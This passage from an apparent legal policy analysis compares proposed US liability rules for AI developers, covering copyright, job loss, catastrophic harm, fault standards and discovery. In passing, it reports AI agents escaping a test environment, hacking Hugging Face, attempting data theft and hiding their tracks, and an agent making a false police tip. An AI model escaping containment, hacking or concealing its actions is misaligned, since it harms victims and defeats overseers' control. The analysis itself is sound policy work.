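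Unions also want the dilution argument to succeed. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and both Writers Guilds filed a joint brief against fair use, arguing that unlicensed training also harms "the countless professionals behind the work" (Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). Dilution is probably the closest current American law comes to treating displacement as an injury. But it only helps defeat a fair use defence in a copyright case, so any money would go to the copyright owner. A session musician who lost work because of the same model would usually have no claim.

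### A right to sue over consent

In July 2025, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), which would avoid the fair use defense by creating a new federal tort, separate from copyright, for using a person's "covered data" without "express, prior consent". Covered data includes any copyrighted material that an individual generated, registered or not, and the bill lists AI training among the prohibited uses. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a statement from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal said people needed their own legal tools so that they were "not relying on government enforcement alone".

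A successful claimant would receive her actual losses, three times the defendant's profits from the use, or $1,000, whichever was greatest. She could also win punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. Companies could not use their terms of service to force her into private arbitration or stop her from joining a class action, and consent buried in those terms would not count. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

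These provisions would help several people whom copyright leaves out. Writers excluded from the *Bartz* settlement because their work wasn't registered could sue. A screenwriter whose studio owns the script could apparently sue too, because the bill requires that an individual generated the material, not that she owns the rights. The claims handler might also have a small claim if the model that replaced her was trained on letters that could be linked to her. But she would be suing over the use of the letters, so she could collect the $1,000 even if she had kept her job.

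The minimum award seems to apply once per person, not once per work, which makes it less generous than it looks. Under ordinary copyright law, the novelist would get at least $6,000 for her eight books if she had registered them in time and won. The multiple of profits could be worth far more, but she would have to show what share of a developer's profits came from eight books among millions.

The bill's breadth is its main weakness. It defines covered data as almost any information that someone could link to a specific person, and it applies to "any person" who uses such data in commerce. Read literally, it could let a politician sue a newspaper for reporting on him without permission. It also does not mention fair use, whereas Senator Blackburn's later draft does. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of the features that reconcile copyright with free speech, so developers would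 probably challenge a law that omitted it. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, still showed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

### Lost jobs

In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and driven their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost because the judges, though they accepted that the rival had cost them money, held that he had done them no legal wrong. Common-law courts have held ever since that a business that takes customers by being cheaper or better owes nothing to those it ruins.

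A competitor may not lie about a rival, threaten its customers or persuade someone to break a contract. In *Tuttle v. Buck*, a 1909 case, Minnesota's supreme court allowed a barber to sue a banker who had allegedly set up a competing barbershop purely to put him out of business. But a developer that sells a letter-writing model to an insurer wants the insurer's money and has no particular wish to harm the claims handler who loses her job. In most cases the insurer has not wronged her either, because nearly every state lets employers dismiss workers without giving a reason, unless a contract, a union agreement or a law against discrimination prevents it. It would be odd to hold the developer liable for a dismissal that was lawful for the employer.

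Even if the developer had been careless, the claims handler would face a second obstacle. The loss is purely economic, meaning that it does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), workers at a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the men who had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court refused them compensation because they did not own the propeller. In 2001, New York's highest court rejected a claim from a delicatessen that had to close for five weeks after part of an office tower's wall fell near it on Madison Avenue. The delicatessen would have had a claim if the bricks had broken its window.

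The rule has a practical purpose, though it can seem arbitrary. One accident can injure a few people and cost thousands of others money, and their losses cause further losses to suppliers and employees. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Some states make exceptions for victims whom the defendant could have identified in advance. New Jersey, for example, let an airline sue over a chemical leak that forced it out of its terminal at Newark. A developer that advertises a replacement for claims handlers can foresee who will lose work. But the exception would not save the claims handler's case, because there was no leak or other careless act to sue over.

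Congress could override both obstacles, but the best-known bill on AI and jobs, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would not. Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, but it would not compensate any of those workers. The figures could still be useful, because any later compensation scheme would need a record of which employers had replaced workers and how many.

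Unions have not made compensation their main request to Congress either. In 2026 the AFL-CIO, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations sent members a letter asking for a federal baseline of worker protection that states could exceed (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour-market data, but did not ask for a right to sue developers over lost jobs. Unions can support developer liability for many other reasons, but this letter suggests that they do not yet expect it to cover lost jobs.

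### Deaths, damage and irreparable losses

The man with the oxygen concentrator has suffered a bodily injury, which tort law has always covered. If he proves his case, he can recover money for his medical bills, lost earnings and pain. If he dies, state wrongful-death laws let his family sue. A hospital could recover for equipment that a power surge destroyed, and a restaurant could recover for spoiled food if the court counts it as damaged property.

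Courts have nevertheless denied compensation to some injured people because an accident harmed so many at once. When New York City lost power in July 1977, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss fell on a dark basement staircase in his building. Another case had already established that the electricity company, Con Edison, was grossly negligent. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed Strauss no duty, because his landlord was the customer for the building's common areas. The judges said they wanted to keep liability within manageable bounds. A developer whose agent caused a blackout would surely cite the case. The man on oxygen could answer that Con Edison failed to deliver a service, whereas the agent attacked the grid. He could also rely on the broad Florida duty that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*.

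The pure economic loss rule also weakens the argument that liability deters catastrophes. In the earlier example, a developer was deciding whether to spend $20 million on testing that would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion blackout. Suppose $4 billion of that loss is injuries and property damage, and the rest is sales and wages lost by people who were otherwise unharmed. If the developer has to pay only for the $4 billion, testing reduces its expected liability by $2 million, so it will skip the testing even under strict liability. Compensable losses would have to reach $40 billion for the testing to be worth its price. Catastrophic-risk advocates therefore have a strong reason to care about which losses are compensable, as well as about the standard of fault.

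Congress solved this problem for oil spills with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets fishermen and hotel owners claim lost profits even if the oil never touched their property. A similar provision for AI accidents would let the restaurant recover its lost profits as well as the value of its spoiled food. It would not help the claims handler, because her loss did not result from an accident.

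Money cannot compensate for some losses. Damages for a death go to the survivors, and some states, including New York, have largely limited them to the family's financial losses, so a defendant may pay little for the death of a retired person. By comparison, US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they assess safety rules. If an AI system killed most of humanity, there might be no courts left to hear a claim, and a developer that expected this would have no judgment to fear. A permanent loss of human control could also be disastrous without causing an injury that a court knows how to value in money.

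Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a partial remedy. When a model causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and the evidence shows that its developer had accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would owe the $10 million plus $100 million, the expected loss from that disaster. A great advantage of this approach is that companies would pay before a catastrophe, while people can still collect. But it works only if smaller accidents happen first, and a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change.

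### Whether one rule could cover all three

A single tort rule could cover a teenager harmed by a chatbot, a patient harmed by a blackout and a hospital with ruined equipment. Each plaintiff would have to link a physical injury or property damage to something the developer did. Legislators can require a minimum scale of harm without changing the basic claim, as the ARCH Act, a bill on catastrophic harm, would do. Copying needs a separate rule because a creator whose work is copied may have no measurable loss. Both rules could be in one statute and share provisions such as a private right of action and a ban on forced arbitration.

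Job losses are much harder to include. If a liability statute defined harm as injury and property damage, a claims handler replaced by AI would get nothing. If it covered every financial loss, a taxi company could sue over passengers lost to self-driving cars, and a software company could sue over customers lost to a better product.

Unions make the main argument for including her anyway, which is that it would be fair, since companies that gain by replacing workers rarely compensate them voluntarily. Suppose the claims handler earned $60,000 a year and the insurer replaces her with a model that costs $10,000 a year. The insurer saves $50,000 a year. If the developer owed her one year's pay and added it to the price, the insurer would recover the cost in a little over 14 months. She would have a year to find other work, and the insurer would still have a reason to adopt the model. Such an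 award would resemble workers' compensation, under which American employers have paid fixed benefits for workplace injuries for about a century, without anyone having to prove fault.

Under this scheme, it would be hard to prove what caused a job loss and who was responsible. An insurer may cut staff because of AI, falling sales, outsourcing or a combination of these, and the model may combine products from several developers. Young people whom the insurer never hired would have no claim, although they may lose as much as those it dismissed. Liability would also give employers and developers a reason to deny that AI had caused any layoff, which would distort the data that Hawley and Warner want to collect. The same argument for compensation would have applied to spreadsheets and cash machines, which also took over paid work.

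A levy on AI revenue could support displaced workers without requiring them to prove which model caused their job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme, is a rough precedent. For decades it funded retraining and extra benefits for workers who lost jobs to imports, until its authority to accept new groups lapsed in 2022. Workers had to show that trade had contributed to their layoffs, but they did not have to identify a wrongdoer. That seems a better model for handling claims than a lawsuit.

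The argument for liability is much stronger when the developer took something from the worker it displaced. An actor who loses three days' work to a digital copy of her face can point out that the studio and its supplier used her likeness without her consent. Her lost wages then help measure the damage from a wrong the law already partly recognises, so compensating her does not require making competition itself unlawful.

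## How much fault a claimant must show

Once a court accepts that an injury counts, the claimant has to show how much the developer was at fault. American law has several standards, and the choice of standard can decide the case. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could spend $20 million on testing that would reduce the expected harm from a blackout by $25 million. If it skips the testing and an agent causes a blackout, the man with the oxygen concentrator should win under negligence, because the precaution was worth its cost. He would probably lose if he had to prove recklessness, because skipping a precaution whose benefit barely exceeds its cost doesn't show indifference to other people's safety. If the developer did the testing and the blackout happened anyway, he could win only under strict liability.

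In 2026, members of Congress and the Future of Life Institute drafted bills that cover most of this range. The labels sponsors and reporters give the bills do not reliably indicate how much fault a claimant must show under each one.

### Recklessness and the hacking statute

A developer is reckless if it knows of a serious danger, or knows facts that would make the danger obvious to anyone, and doesn't take a precaution whose burden is slight compared with the danger. Suppose its testers report three times that agents are escaping from their test environment, its engineers propose a $200,000 fix, and its executives decline to pay for it. A jury could find that reckless. But the claimant needs the reports to prove it, and a developer that did hardly any testing may not have any.

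At the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, Senator Hawley argued that if a company makes an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Roll Call reported that he planned to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, described him at the same hearing as pushing for "strict developer liability", which is close to the opposite of a recklessness standard.

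The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced the next day with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, seems to use neither standard for developers. The most detailed account, a Taiwanese news report titled *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate rules for the operator (whoever runs the agent) and the developer. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking. Stanciuc likewise describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

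For developers, this is a negligence rule. "Should have known" means careless ignorance is no excuse. A developer with reasonable safeguards would escape liability, which it could not do under strict liability. The knowledge requirement would rarely protect a frontier developer, because these companies routinely test how well their models hack and often publish the results, so most of the argument in court would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

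The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which Congress wrote with human hackers in mind. Someone who breaks into a computer can be liable under the statute for damage he didn't mean to cause, but only if he intended the break-in. When about 1,200 OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026, entered Hugging Face's systems and tried to steal data and cover their tracks, probably no human had intended the break-in. The statute lets victims of hacking sue, but since 2001 it has ruled out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. The bill would apparently allow roughly that kind of claim against the developers of AI agents, which would remove, for one kind of software, a protection the whole industry has had for 25 years.

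*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill also carries criminal penalties for both developers and operators. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. A criminal penalty for failing to take reasonable care would be unusual in federal law. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for making threats because the trial judge had let the jury convict him for what amounted to negligence. Congress can make negligence a crime if it does so clearly, as it has for some water pollution. But a polluter can usually find out what its permit allows, whereas nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable safeguard against an agent that hacks, so defendants would argue that the law gave them no fair warning.

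### Finding the missing precaution

Under ordinary negligence, the patient's lawyer has to identify something the developer should have done differently. She might argue that it should have tested the agent without a live internet connection, or had someone watching its logs overnight. She would then call an expert to testify that the precaution was practical and would have prevented the blackout. The AI LEAD Act, in the text on congress.wiki, applies a similar test of whether a developer failed to use reasonable care in design.

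The developer would probably reply that its rivals don't take the precaution either. Learned Hand rejected that defence in 1932 in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tug that lost its barge in a storm off New Jersey. A working radio would have picked up the storm warnings in time for the tug's master to take shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The ruling matters for frontier AI because the industry consists of a few companies racing one another, and they may all be skipping the same precautions. But the claimant must still name a precaution that exists. Nobody has a reliable method of ensuring that a very capable model always does what its developer intended, so in the worst accidents the claimant might have no such precaution to name.

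### What makes a model defective

Product liability has a reputation for being stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would settle the question Judge Conway faced in *Garcia* by defining a frontier model as a product even if the company delivers it as a service. The bill also treats the model's outputs as part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Conway had allowed claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed, and the bill would remove that division. A developer could still raise the First Amendment, which no state statute can override.

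The claimant must also show that the model was defective. The bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and adds factors for the court to consider, including whether a person could realistically have understood what the model was doing and stopped it. A shutdown command wouldn't protect the developer from liability if an agent does its damage in two minutes and the person with authority to shut it down needs half an hour. The court would also consider whether the developer had reasonable protection against theft and misuse, and whether its testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence.

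Most of those matters concern the developer's conduct, and "reasonable" means much the same as it does in negligence. A company that tested thoroughly and built in usable controls would have a good defence. The claimant could have a better chance in some states, where courts also treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Elsewhere the bill would mainly help her by limiting the developer's defences. The developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously, and complying with regulations or industry practice would not be a complete defence. It would also count as the manufacturer unless it proved that somebody else had altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count.

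The bill covers much more than catastrophes. It defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks across at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. A single death is enough, so a parent in Megan Garcia's position could sue under it.

*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the institute's two-page case for the bill, says that liability would fall only on frontier developers, not on start-ups or ordinary software companies. The bill is broader than that. It counts a company as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations *or* if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, so a start-up that maintains a capable model could qualify without ever having trained a large one. Replacing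 "or" with "and" would fix this. The bill also makes distributors and deployers jointly liable with the developer if their own acts helped to cause the harm, a larger departure that looks deliberate. A hospital that switched off an agent's safeguards could be sued alongside the agent's developer.

Product liability also leaves an important gap for rogue agents, because it generally applies only to things that companies sell or distribute. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), points out that it will miss many harms from models that a developer uses only internally, stolen models and models given away free. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so Hugging Face could have trouble bringing a product claim however defective they were. The institute's bill classifies every frontier model as a product, but doesn't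 expressly remove the usual requirement of a sale.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The institute's other model bill drops the question of fault altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. That spares the claimant an argument over whether AI is too common to qualify. She would have to prove that a frontier developer's model caused the harm and that the harm was catastrophic, which means at least one of the following:

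- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The infrastructure category has no minimum number of victims, so the man with the oxygen concentrator could probably sue even if nobody died in the blackout. There is some doubt because the bill gives the right to sue to a person "suffering catastrophic harm", and his own harm is one stay in intensive care. A court would presumably read the phrase to include anyone hurt in a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the bill covers lost wages and sales, which made up $46 billion of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example. If it doesn't, even strict liability might give the developer too little reason to pay for the testing.

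Fixed thresholds also create odd results just below them. If an agent destroys $900 million of property, the owners have to prove negligence or a defect, but at $1.1 billion they don't. Deaths can be counted together if they occur within twelve months and involve models from the same developer, so the bill could in principle cover a long series of chatbot suicides. But a family relying on this would have to prove that the developer's models had caused 99 deaths besides their own child's. Few families could afford that, although a state attorney general might. Attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit in infrastructure cases.

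Under the bill, a company is a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would take almost four months to complete a run of that size. The figure is in square brackets, as a suggestion that states can adopt or change. Because the threshold applies to the company rather than the particular model, a large developer would also be strictly liable for a small model that could cause a catastrophe. A company that had never carried out such a large run would fall outside the bill even if its model were equally dangerous, and this will probably become more common as training methods improve.

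Liability extends along what the bill calls the chain of development. If one frontier developer trains a base model and another improves it, a victim can collect the full sum from either, and the developers can then argue over their shares. If someone made the harmful model by distillation, which means training it to imitate another model's answers, the chain also includes the developer of the imitated model. Rivals sometimes distil models without permission, so a developer might have to pay for a catastrophe caused by an unauthorised imitation of its work, although the bill excludes contributions too remote to be a proximate cause.

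The ARCH Act exempts deployers, resellers, cloud providers, users, suppliers of data and tools, and accredited universities from liability under the Act unless they are frontier developers themselves or under a developer's managerial control. Other law applies to them, so a criminal who used a model to attack the grid would still be liable. The bill's findings justify the exemption on the ground that contracts already push liability onto smaller businesses. However, the exemption treats a careless deployer more leniently than a careful developer. If a utility gave an agent far too much access to its control room, the utility would face only a negligence claim, while the developer would be strictly liable.

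A special rule makes developers that release open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those involving modified versions. If a developer publishes a model in January 2027, it is liable if criminals use an altered copy to poison a city's water in December 2031, but apparently not if the attack comes in February 2032. Liability has no time limit for developers that keep their weights private, but they can withdraw a dangerous model, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The cut-off partly addresses companies' worry that strict liability would put an end to open models, though five years is a long time in AI. The protection is also uncertain, because the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm from frontier models and makes no exception for old releases. A claimant in the sixth year could try to rely on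 that rule instead.

### Liability for careful developers

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Trahan news release, carried by Targeted News Service). Stanciuc reports that it would also hold developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Their liability would not be limited to catastrophes on the ARCH Act's scale. Wu (2026) notes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. That would include people like the patient, who never used the model or accepted its terms of service.

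Liability despite reasonable care can take two forms. A blasting contractor has to pay for damage even if everyone involved behaved perfectly. A delivery company has to pay when its driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, however carefully it chose and trained him, but it normally owes nothing if he drove well and the pedestrian stepped out in front of him. The second form, called vicarious liability, would make an AI developer pay when its agent did something that would be wrongful for a person, such as breaking into a computer. The word "misconduct" in the CLAIM Act's name suggests that Trahan may have something like this in mind. Vicarious liability would be narrower than the ARCH Act's rule in one respect, because an agent can contribute to a disaster without doing anything that would be wrong for a human. Courts would also have to decide whether to judge an agent's carelessness against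 a competent human or against other AI agents, which might be much better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified at the September hearing, proposed a different combination (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, 2026). He recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death in an AI-related cyber incident. For other damage and losses from an AI agent's cyberattack, he suggested amending the hacking statute so that victims could sue. Both proposals cover deployers as well as developers. Ohm told the senators that the Hugging Face attack had exposed gaps in the law that many people had long expected, and that no law required AI companies to report when somebody hacked or exploited their frontier models.

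Ohm's strict rule has no minimum number of deaths, so it avoids the ARCH Act's threshold problem. But whether it applies depends on how the harm happened. The patient could use the rule if an agent cut the power by hacking the grid, but probably not if a utility had installed the agent to manage the grid and it made a terrible decision, even though his injury would be the same.

The table shows how three claimants might fare against a developer under the proposals whose scope is clearest.

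| Proposal | Company whose data an agent steals | Patient injured when an agent hacks the grid | Family of one teenager who dies after using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Could win if safeguards were unreasonable | Could probably win if safeguards were unreasonable | No claim |
| Product liability bill | Doubtful, especially if the developer never released the agent | Could win if the model was defective | Could win if the model was defective |
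| ARCH Act | No claim unless the theft disrupts critical infrastructure | Could win without proving fault | No claim unless the developer's models cause 100 deaths in a year |
| Ohm's proposals | Could sue under the hacking statute | Could win without proving fault | No claim |

The family has a claim under only one of the four, even though much of the actual litigation is over suicides. Families could still bring the ordinary negligence and product claims they are already bringing, because both of the institute's bills preserve existing law.

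### The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, notes that legal scholars have mostly been hostile to negligence as a rule for AI. Gabriel Weil, one of the best-known critics, argued in a 2024 paper on catastrophic risk that courts apply negligence too narrowly. They look for a particular precaution that the developer failed to take, and seldom ask whether it should have built or released the system at all. A developer could adopt every known safety method, still not understand its model, and release it without being negligent. Weil therefore wants courts to treat the training and deployment of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. On this view, the lack of any known precaution, which would be a defence in a negligence case, is a reason to impose liability.

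Ramakrishnan defends a modified form of negligence. He objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does while other people receive much of the benefit. The release described earlier would earn the developer $30 million and leave $25 million of expected harm even after $20 million of testing. Suppose hospitals and water companies would also use the model to find holes in their security, and would gain $100 million in benefits without paying the developer for them. Under strict liability the developer expects to lose $15 million, so it doesn't release the model, even though the release would make society $85 million better off. Under negligence it can release the model, because a jury can consider the benefits to others when deciding what was reasonable.

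That argument works only if the outside benefits are large. Without the $100 million, the release would cost society $15 million and the negligence rule would still allow it. Capable models plainly produce benefits that their developers can't charge for, but they also produce harms that nobody traces to a developer, and it is hard to know which are larger. A government could also pay for the benefits separately, for example by subsidising security tools for hospitals, while making developers strictly liable for the harm. Ramakrishnan's objection seems strongest for models that help defenders as much as attackers, and weakest for a system used mainly to make its developer's next model.

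His other main argument is that negligence covers whatever a developer does carelessly, including leaving its weights open to theft, running a dangerous agent inside the company, or handing a model to the wrong person. If a developer sold a powerful biology model to a buyer it had never checked, and the buyer used it to make a pathogen, a claim for a defect would be hard to win, because the model might have worked exactly as designed. A claim that the developer was careless in choosing its customer might be easier. A strict-liability statute could cover such cases too, and the ARCH Act covers some of them, but only because its drafters expected them.

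Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law has a serious gap, because it rarely protects people against purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the developer didn't commit the fraud and owed her no duty to prevent it. Weil's warning to Bloomberg about agents' crimes concerned a similar gap. Ramakrishnan would expand the duty of care to require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what criminal law or the law of intentional torts forbids people to do. The defrauded customer could then sue, though she would still have to show that the developer had been careless. He would also let some claimants reach a jury by proving that a model had plainly malfunctioned.

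The two positions are closer than their labels suggest, since both would make developers pay in many cases where they might now escape liability, and neither treats liability as enough. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, since a worrying test result can become evidence against them. Strict liability removes part of this problem because claimants don't have to prove fault, so a memo about a known danger can't be used to establish it. But developers would still have reason not to keep logs that might prove their model caused the harm. He concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed, with government or neutral experts checking how developers investigate and reduce risks. Sacks and Bessent, who prefer liability to new rules, would find little support in his article, which defends the less demanding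 standard of liability.

A law can also use more than one standard. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 article by Matthew Scherer that proposed strict liability for AI unless a specialised agency had certified it as safe, to give companies a reason to seek approval. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) called for more work on combining approaches to AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's two bills already combine standards, applying strict liability to catastrophes and a defect test to smaller harms. This division seems sensible because strict liability is most useful where nobody can say what adequate care would have been. But it makes the thresholds important, since the families of 99 victims could reasonably ask why their claims should be harder to prove than those of the families of 100.

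### What creators and workers would gain

Replacing negligence with strict liability in tort would do little for creators, because copyright already gives them something close to strict liability. How careful the developer was mainly affects the size of the award. The novelist would gain nothing from the change, since her main obstacle is fair use, which the institute's bills don't mention and the hacking bill doesn't concern.

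The ARCH Act is unlikely to help creators whose books were copied for training, even though the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid for copied books exceeds the Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The Act applies to harm caused by a model, and Anthropic copied the books before the models it trained on them existed. "Damage to property" also normally refers to physical damage. Creators would find the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal on consent more useful. Hawley's office presented it as a bar on training with copyrighted work without permission, and the developer's precautions would be irrelevant under it.

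Fault could matter more when a user does the copying. Suppose someone clones a singer's voice with a developer's tool and releases a fake album. The user has wronged her, but he may be anonymous or have no money. To hold the developer liable, she may have to show what it knew or intended, or that it was careless in offering the tool without safeguards. Her loss is financial, so an ordinary negligence claim could fail because the developer owed her no duty. Ramakrishnan's expanded duty might help her if courts applied it to tools used to misappropriate a person's voice. The ARCH Act would not help her, although its standard of fault is much easier to meet.

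These standards don't help the claims handler, because none of them makes replacing her a wrong, but the defect standard could help other union members. Workers' compensation generally stops an employee from suing her employer over an injury at work, but not from suing the company that made a defective machine. A warehouse worker crushed by a robot that a frontier model was directing could sue the developer under the institute's product liability bill, even if fewer than 500 people were hurt.

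Even so, the public case for these bills has come mainly from people worried about dangerous AI. The institute's two model bills name no endorsers, and 葉's account of the Hawley-Murphy bill mentions no union or creator body. None of the five witnesses at the September hearing represented creators or workers. They were Ohm, the heads of three groups that study the abilities and risks of advanced AI (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project), and an executive from the industrial security company Dragos.

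## How a claimant proves what happened inside an AI company

The cyclist in the earlier example could look for a witness who saw the driver reading his phone. Someone harmed by an AI model can rarely find comparable evidence, because the training data, test results and logs are on the developer's computers. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill describes developers' access to this material as "functionally exclusive". Even under strict liability, a claimant would have to show that a particular company's model had harmed her.

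### What each claimant has to show

An illustrator who finds an AI-generated picture that looks like one of hers can't win a copyright case on resemblance alone, because the law allows two people to make similar works independently. She needs direct evidence of copying, or substantial evidence of copying together with proof that the developer had access to her picture. A bestselling novelist can establish access by showing that her books are widely available. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an artist whose work few people have seen may have no way to rule out coincidence except through an expensive lawsuit. California already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these are too general to show whether a particular picture was used.

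The claims handler's lawyer would want to know how the insurer used software in its decisions. Replacing her with a model is generally lawful, so this matters mainly if the insurer also used software to choose whom to dismiss, and the software favoured younger staff. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that a company's screening tools had discriminated against him in more than 100 applications. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read his application. In 2024 a federal judge let his main claims proceed. Few claimants will have such a good clue, and to prove bias they also need the results for other applicants.

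The man with the oxygen concentrator has the most to prove. He must show that an AI agent caused the blackout, rather than a storm or a human hacker, and find out whose model the agent ran on. Unless strict liability applies, he must also trace the agent's behaviour to a defect or a careless act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done, so the utility's logs might be incomplete. The developer might not know what happened either, as Anthropic apparently didn't for months after its agent's false tip to the police.

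### Disclosure of training data

In American courts, claimants can demand documents from the other side through discovery, but only after they have sued and usually after their case has survived a motion to dismiss. Discovery can be very effective for claimants who can afford it. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

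California's AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have let creators find out, before suing, whether a developer had trained a model on their work. The final version, in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), would have required developers to take requests through their websites. An illustrator would have proved her identity and given the copyright registration numbers of her pictures. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its datasets for exact or substantially similar copies, including cropped and resized ones, and send her a list of what it found. The bill would not have made the developer pay her or stop using her pictures.

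A developer that failed to answer would owe the illustrator $1,000 for each day it was late, or her actual losses if they were greater. But under a late amendment, she would have to give 30 days' notice before suing, and the developer could cancel the violation by answering within that time. It could therefore ignore every request until a notice arrived, answer within the 30 days and owe nothing. The bill also required developers to keep the requests they received, but not the datasets. A developer that had deleted a dataset after training could fully comply by searching its remaining records and finding nothing.

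SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association sponsored the bill. The Writers Guild of America West supported it, as did California's AFL-CIO federation, which gave it some backing from organised labour outside entertainment. The committee's list of supporters includes no organisation concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 16, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee held it on August 13, 2026, according to that committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The session ended without a full Senate vote, so supporters would need a new bill in 2027.

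The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), had told senators on June 1 that the bill imposed an "effectively impossible" burden. At that time, the bill required each developer to compile and maintain a list of the copyrighted works in its training data. EFF pointed out that nobody can run mass automated searches of the Copyright Office's records. A single website may hold millions of photographs and comments with no sign of who owns them, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), an EFF article that Techdirt reprinted, adds that large companies could hire lawyers and compliance teams, while smaller developers usually couldn't.

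The sponsors replied at a hearing a week later (transcribed in CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist who makes tools that protect artists' images from AI, testified that the basic algorithm for finding near-identical files dates from 1993 and that storage companies sell products based on it. Tim Friedlander, president of the voice actors' association, said that aerospace companies track billions of parts. Bauer-Kahan also accepted amendments that removed the duty to compile a list.

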